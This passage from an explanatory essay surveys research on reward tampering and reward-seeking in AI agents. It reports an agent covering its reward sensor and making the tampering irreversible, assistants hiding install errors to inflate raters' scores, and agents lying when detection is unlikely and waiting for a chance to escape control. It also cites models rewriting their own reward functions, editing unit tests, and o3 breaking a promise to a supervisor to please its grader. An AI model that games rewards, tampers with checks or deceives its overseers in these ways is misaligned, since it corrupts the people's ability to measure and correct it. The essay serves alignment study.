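But the agent may gain by changing what the experiment would show. This is an inference from Kosoy's definition, not one of her theorems. Under the short experiment described earlier, in which the robot waits and looks once, the reward is 1 for a clean floor and 1.25 for a covered sensor. A planning robot at $\gamma = 0.9$ would choose to cover the sensor with a towel, because the total discounted reward is 12.5 if the towel stays on and 10 if the floor stays clean. In a causal diagram, the reward now depends on how the environment would respond to the robot, and both cleaning the floor and covering the sensor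 change that response.

A longer experiment helps only against tampering that it can undo or detect. If the robot glues the towel down, an experiment can't remove it but might still detect it. While the robot vacuums a clean floor, a working sensor gives twenty "clean" readings in a row with probability 0.12, whereas a covered one always does, so the designer could give such a run a low score. But if the tampering is perfect and permanent, no instrumental reward function can distinguish it from a clean floor, just as none could distinguish the win and lose rooms after the agent changed the board. An agent that can tamper may therefore have a reason to make the tampering irreversible.

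The designer could block this by putting the sensor out of reach, which removes the arrow from the robot's actions to $\Theta_2$. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. Another defence is a semi-instrumental reward, which can drop to 0 after any history in which the robot covered the sensor. This works only against tampering that the designer can recognise from the record of actions and observations.

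A third defence adapts an idea from Everitt and colleagues, who stop an agent from influencing its reward program by having it use the program that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the kitchen, the designer could score the actual floor using the sensor as it would have been if the robot had never touched the sensor. That requires a model in which the floor and the sensor are separate variables. An instrumental state is not divided into such variables, so a designer who uses this defence gives up some of the independence from models that made Kosoy's definition attractive.

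### Reward as reinforcement

In the second case, the agent never receives the reward as an input. A common method, the *policy gradient*, changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, $G$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each of two equally likely actions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $G = 1$, one update raises the probability of the action taken from 0.5 to 0.73. The reward determines the size of the change, but it is not an input to $\pi$.

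Turner uses this mechanism to argue in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents won't generally care about reward. He imagines a person who presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Turner argues that when the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of seeking the button and can predict that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of tidying. A robot that cares about tidy rooms would therefore leave the button alone, much as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

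Turner counts an agent as a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He grants that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume the agent tries everything, which a real agent can't safely do. He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it selects for agents that want reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things.

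Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment that this equality rarely holds. Once an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward tends to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden made the same point about human ratings, which nearly always differ a little from any other goal. Suppose a rater misjudges one task in twenty. An agent that does every task properly earns 95% of the possible reward. An agent that correctly predicts the rater can behave identically on the other nineteen tasks but earns all of the reward, so training should favour it.

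Another commenter, jacob_cannell, objected that Turner's agent has an odd mixture of abilities. If it can predict how a reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, and an agent that plans with a model would normally use that prediction to get more reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model. He thereby conceded that the setting matters, but the note doesn't answer Christiano's objection, which is about which policies gradient descent selects.

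Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, defended the weaker claim that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. After a few early examples in which the task and the reward coincide, it might come to want to do the task, get the reward, or both. If it wants to do the task and is capable enough, it may avoid situations that would change that goal. Small differences in reward don't necessarily determine what it wants, because other parts of training, such as a preference for simpler policies, can outweigh them.

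Turner's essay adds a qualification that matters for language models. If an agent trains on many different tasks, habits specific to one task are reinforced only occasionally, while every task can reinforce thinking about reward. Turner hadn't yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

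A reward strengthens only behaviour that earns it, whatever the agent comes to want, and people often assign rewards without seeing everything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent trains on a reward model that learns from people's comparisons, like those of clips described earlier. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when these people see only partial observations in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

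For a sequence of states $\vec s$ that produces observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, the rater estimates the return by averaging over what might have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big].$$

Here $G$ is the true return and $B$ is the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater more often chooses the attempt with the higher estimate, with a probability that depends on the difference between the two estimates. If comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The best policy under that model maximises how good its work looks to the rater.

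In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Some made-up values show how this can go wrong. A working installation is worth 1, and a failed one is worth 0, or −0.1 if the assistant hides the error. A long log that proves success takes time to read, which lowers the value of a working installation to 0.8. A trusting rater who sees a short log with no errors assigns a probability of 0.9 to the installation having worked, while a suspicious rater assigns 0.5.

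| What happened | True value | Trusting rater's estimate | Suspicious rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, error visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, error hidden | −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Worked, short log | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Worked, long log | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With either rater, an assistant that has failed gets more reward for hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, making performance look better than it is. With the suspicious rater, an assistant that has succeeded also gets more reward for the long log, although the user would be better off with the short one. This is *overjustification*, accepting a worse outcome to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues prove, again for observations without randomness, that a policy that is best under $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not under the true return shows at least one of these behaviors.

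The rater's estimate and the belief-based reward both average over hidden facts, but only the rater's estimate creates an incentive to deceive, because the rater doesn't know the assistant's policy. The trusting rater may be right at first that 90% of clean logs come from working installations. Training then makes hidden errors more common, but the rater's belief stays the same. Lang and colleagues note that if the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the policy's estimated and true values would be equal.

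A learner that knows how the rater forms beliefs can correct for their effect on the ratings. With this correction, the ratings sometimes determine the true return up to a constant. In other cases, they leave so much ambiguity that the agent could still do arbitrarily badly. The correction also needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which a real developer would rarely have.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

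An AI assistant could learn to hide errors even if its developers punished every deception they noticed. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes traces this to what he calls *behaviorist* rewards, which depend only on visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world. Under such rewards, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie earns an agent a reward of 0.2 whether or not anyone notices it, and getting caught brings a penalty of 1. A lie that the developers catch 30% of the time loses 0.1 on average, so training discourages it, but one that they catch 10% of the time gains 0.1, so training reinforces it.

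Byrnes argues that the agent will generalise from such cases, come to favour breaking rules whenever it can get away with it, and eventually behave well while looking for a chance to escape control. His argument is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, but he extends it to language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. The calculation shows why rewards can favour undetected lies, but not how far an agent will generalise from small ones.

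*Non-behaviorist* rewards also depend on what happens inside the agent. Curiosity bonuses are one example, and by this definition belief-based rewards are another. Byrnes thinks much of human morality depends on these rewards, including the pride people feel when nobody is watching and they imagine a friend's approval.

Byrnes's spider example shows how they could help. Evolution can build in an unpleasant response to the sight of a spider, but it can't directly detect a spider that is nearby but out of view. If only the sight were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes, much as the robot covers its sensor. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward system itself generalises from seeing a spider to believing that there is one, so closing one's eyes doesn't help.

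A reward on thoughts would let a developer penalise a plan to deceive even if nobody caught the deception. But the developer has to identify the right thoughts. As with errors in reading beliefs, mistakes here can lead training to favour thoughts that the reward program misreads. Byrnes offers these ideas as a starting point and doesn't claim to have a working reward function.

### Language models that train on scores they can game

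In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of trials, and that neither harmlessness training nor retraining on honest behaviour eliminated it. The review mainly questions whether models would behave this way outside such an artificial curriculum. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses an equally artificial setting, in which the model can edit the program that evaluates it, and describes this as a stress test that doesn't represent ordinary coding systems.

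In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle gives the agent an observed reward and keeps a hidden score of how well it does what the designer intended. In *Tomato Watering*, the agent can water tomatoes or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with tampering. But the result is weak evidence that the model pursued the observed reward, because that reward could have reached about 55 and the prompt didn't state a goal.

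In *Boat Race*, the agent earns an observed reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on this reward. The two largest models stepped back and forth over one arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned an observed reward of about 50.

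The models therefore failed to maximise even the reward they trained on. They immediately found a behaviour that produced reward, training reinforced it, and they never tried a full lap. In another puzzle, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of outcome. This fits Turner's account of reward as reinforcement, at least for fairly small models on a single narrow task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

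A larger model with broader training may behave differently, but this is hard to test. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by giving models false beliefs.

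Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. If each copy tends to write in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users. Describing only the grader didn't work, because models inferred that everyone else shared its preference.

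Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

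They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Depending on the condition, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

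| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, the late version also responded much more strongly than the early one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences gained influence during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

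Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding construct when the grader supposedly preferred it than when another party did. On short tasks, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than test editing.

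These results count against a strong reading of Turner's essay. The late version of o3 acted on beliefs about its grader, even though a policy gradient never needs to show a model its reward. But the results don't meet his definition of a reward optimizer, because a model that breaks its promise or writes in the grader's preferred style still finishes the task. The results also don't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks.

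If a model can see its score, training could easily strengthen a habit of following it, because the score predicts reward on every task. Feedback can also affect behavior without further training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which models with fixed weights exploited feedback they received while working.

Højmark and colleagues give examples of models following the grader over the user and of models following the user over the grader. In one, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but attached information showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately ignored the user. In another, gpt-5.5 saw that the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, decided that this was a test, and followed the user. These hand-picked examples don't show how common either response is. The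 second model could also have been following a grader, if it chose the user's style because it expected the real evaluator to approve. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a visible score and one without, and compare how they behave when the score and the task conflict.
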